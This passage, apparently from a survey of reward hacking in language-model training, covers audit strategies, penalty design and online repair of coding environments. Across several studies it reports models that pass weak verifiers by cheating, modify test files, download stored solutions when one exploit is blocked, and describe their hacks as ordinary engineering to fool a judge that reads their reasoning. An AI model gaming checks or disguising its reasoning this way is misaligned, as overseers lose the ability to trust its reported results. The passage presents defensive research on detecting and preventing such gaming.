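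where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. For example, suppose $g = (1, 0)$ and $h = (0.6, 0.8)$. Without a correction, the probability of passing rises at a rate of 1, of which hacks account for 0.6 and correct answers for 0.4. The part of $h$ that remains after the projection is $(0, 0.8)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the hacks change at a rate of 0.6 − 0.64 = −0.04, and correct answers at 0.4 + 0.64 = 1.04. The pass rate still rises at 1, but all of the increase now comes from correct answers. A weaker correction, with $\lambda$ below about 0.94, would only slow the growth of hacks.

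This calculation assumes exact gradients and audits that cover all the hacks. Moya and colleagues tested the method under less ideal conditions on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The task was to replace digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audits covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they covered a quarter of them. The results are averages over five seeds, but the task is tiny and the audits made no mistakes.

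When the audit budget is limited, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with the groups in which the fewest rollouts passed. Suppose one rollout in a group of four passes by cheating, which gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. That rollout has an advantage of +1.73. If three of the four pass by cheating, each has an advantage of only +0.58. Auditing the first group takes one strong check and auditing the second takes three, so each check in the first group corrects three times as much advantage.

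The size of the penalty also matters. If the trainer gives the single caught hack a reward of 0, all four rewards are equal and the group provides no learning signal. A reward of −1 gives the hack an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58. In general, if a pass earns $a$ and a failure earns $b$, Li and colleagues give a caught hack $2b - a$, which exactly reverses the advantages in a group whose only passes are hacks.

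They tested this on LeetCode programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter model that was already cheating in 24.2% of its rollouts. Each method had a budget to audit a third of the passing rollouts and used the same penalty. The table gives the share of rollouts that cheated in the last 10 of 40 steps:

| Rollouts sent to the strong verifier | Hacking at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Single passing rollouts, at random | 45.6% to 55.8% |
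| Whole groups, at random | 36.3% to 51.7% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Near zero in all three runs |

The last method used about half as many strong checks as the random ones, because fewer rollouts passed once hacking had declined. With a budget of 10%, it failed in both runs, leaving 40% and 45% of rollouts hacking, but a budget of 20% was enough. In runs that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, scoring a caught hack as an ordinary failure left hacking at 46.4%, while the reversed reward lowered it to 0.04%.

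On arithmetic puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter model, auditing the groups with the fewest passes required 28% of the checks and gave accuracy within about two points of a full audit. Two methods designed to imitate a full audit on average also reduced hacking, but their accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower because random selection made the updates noisy. Li and colleagues note that their main measures, hacking and correctness, did not capture changes in response length. In one run with a rival method, 23.4% of answers to new problems were unreadable, almost all because they reached the length limit. A team should therefore plot length and the share of unfinished answers even if neither affects the reward.

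All of these runs lasted 40 steps and used a strong verifier that the researchers treated as reliable. An unreliable verifier could be especially harmful with this method. A rare correct solution to a hard problem also tends to be the only pass in its group, so the method audits it early. If the strong verifier wrongly rejects the solution, the penalty changes its advantage from +1.73 to −1.73.

### Repairing the environment during training

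Penalising a caught hack leaves the faulty verifier in place. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao et al., 2026) describes a system that fixes the environment while training continues. The system monitors submitted code as it runs, checking for example whether it changes test files or behaves differently in a clean copy of the environment. If a passing rollout looks suspicious, the trainer leaves its reward unchanged and has a second language model repair the environment. Because flagged rollouts keep their reward, hiding a hack from the detector does not increase the policy's reward.

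Later training steps use the repaired version only if it passes three checks: the task description and existing tests must remain intact, the suspicious solution must now fail, and the reference solution and earlier honest solutions must still pass. The last two checks together protect against false alarms. If the suspicious solution was correct, a repair would have to reject it while accepting equivalent solutions, which should be impossible. During two runs, 448 false alarms led to repair attempts, and none of the repairs passed the checks.

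Lu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 160 steps on 256 Python repositories and compared several responses to hacking:

| Response to suspected hacking | Average share of hacks during training | New tasks solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalise rollouts flagged by a judge that reads the reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Remove flagged tasks | 44.6% | 21.7% |
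| Penalise rollouts flagged when the code runs | 0.1% | 38.3% |
| Mask rollouts flagged when the code runs | 0.2% | 40.0% |
| Audit groups with the fewest passes first | 0.2% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment | 0.06% | 46.7% |

When the judge read the model's reasoning, the policy learned to describe its hacks as ordinary engineering. Removing flagged tasks eliminated 251 of the 256 tasks, mostly because false alarms accumulated. Penalties based on running the code stopped the hacking, but they penalized more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks, often because a valid program ran too slowly. The result for auditing groups with the fewest passes supports the findings of Li and colleagues in another environment, although the auditing required 12,160 calls to a verifier that had the correct answers.

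Repairing environments only before training at first fixed just 9 of the 256 repositories, and hacking averaged 37.2%. When the system copied each repair to similar repositories, it fixed 192 and hacking fell to 0.05%. The online version needed only 11 original repairs and 341 copies to cover all 256. Copying probably worked because Lu and colleagues had built the repositories in eight families of 32 with the same weaknesses. A collection as varied as Avalon's would offer fewer chances to reuse a repair.

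The timing of repairs also matters. Lu and colleagues started one run from a model that already hacked in 88.3% of its training rollouts. Repairs reduced this rate to zero within two steps, but after 80 more steps the model still hacked in 85.7% of its attempts on new tasks with the loopholes left open. An evaluation that used only repaired environments would not have detected this.

Each condition appears to have had a single training run, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. The tasks involved one round of editing, and Lu and colleagues have not yet tested the method on agents that work with databases or other services over many turns.

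### Repairs that move the problem elsewhere

Blocking one exploit can lead the policy to another. In the Avalon run, removing solutions from the version history led agents to download them instead. In an environment for building a compiler, Zarov and colleagues guarded against stored answers by grading each submission on altered copies of the public test programs. But the alterations changed only names and spacing, so one submission's stored answers still matched all 518 programs. Changing the programs' structure made 98.6% of the lookups fail. The complete solution is to generate new test programs for every build.

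Zarov and colleagues conclude that a repair should enforce the property the task requires instead of blocking the latest workaround. They keep reference answers outside the sandbox, add hidden tests only for grading, and enforce network rules from outside the sandbox, where the policy can't change them.

A stricter check can block honest work, so Zarov and colleagues measure false alarms in real rollouts before relying on a new rule. Their system only records most warnings that appear while a program runs, and it re-evaluates a block on every call so that one mistake doesn't ruin the rest of a session. They also chose not to stop grading whenever the isolation software failed, because an agent could have disabled the software to avoid a bad grade.

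Finally, the people or models that confirm a hack can disagree about what counts as one. Rajan checked 873 code changes that had passed their tests and become training examples for an open coding model. On inputs described in the bug report, 169 behaved differently from the reference fix. One language model judged 60 of these to be wrong. A second model agreed on 56 and added 32 more, so the estimated share of wrong training examples is 6.4% if both models must judge an example wrong and 10.5% if one is enough. No person labelled these cases. A team that plans to penalise rollouts based on such verdicts should first have people label a random sample, including some that the models considered harmless.
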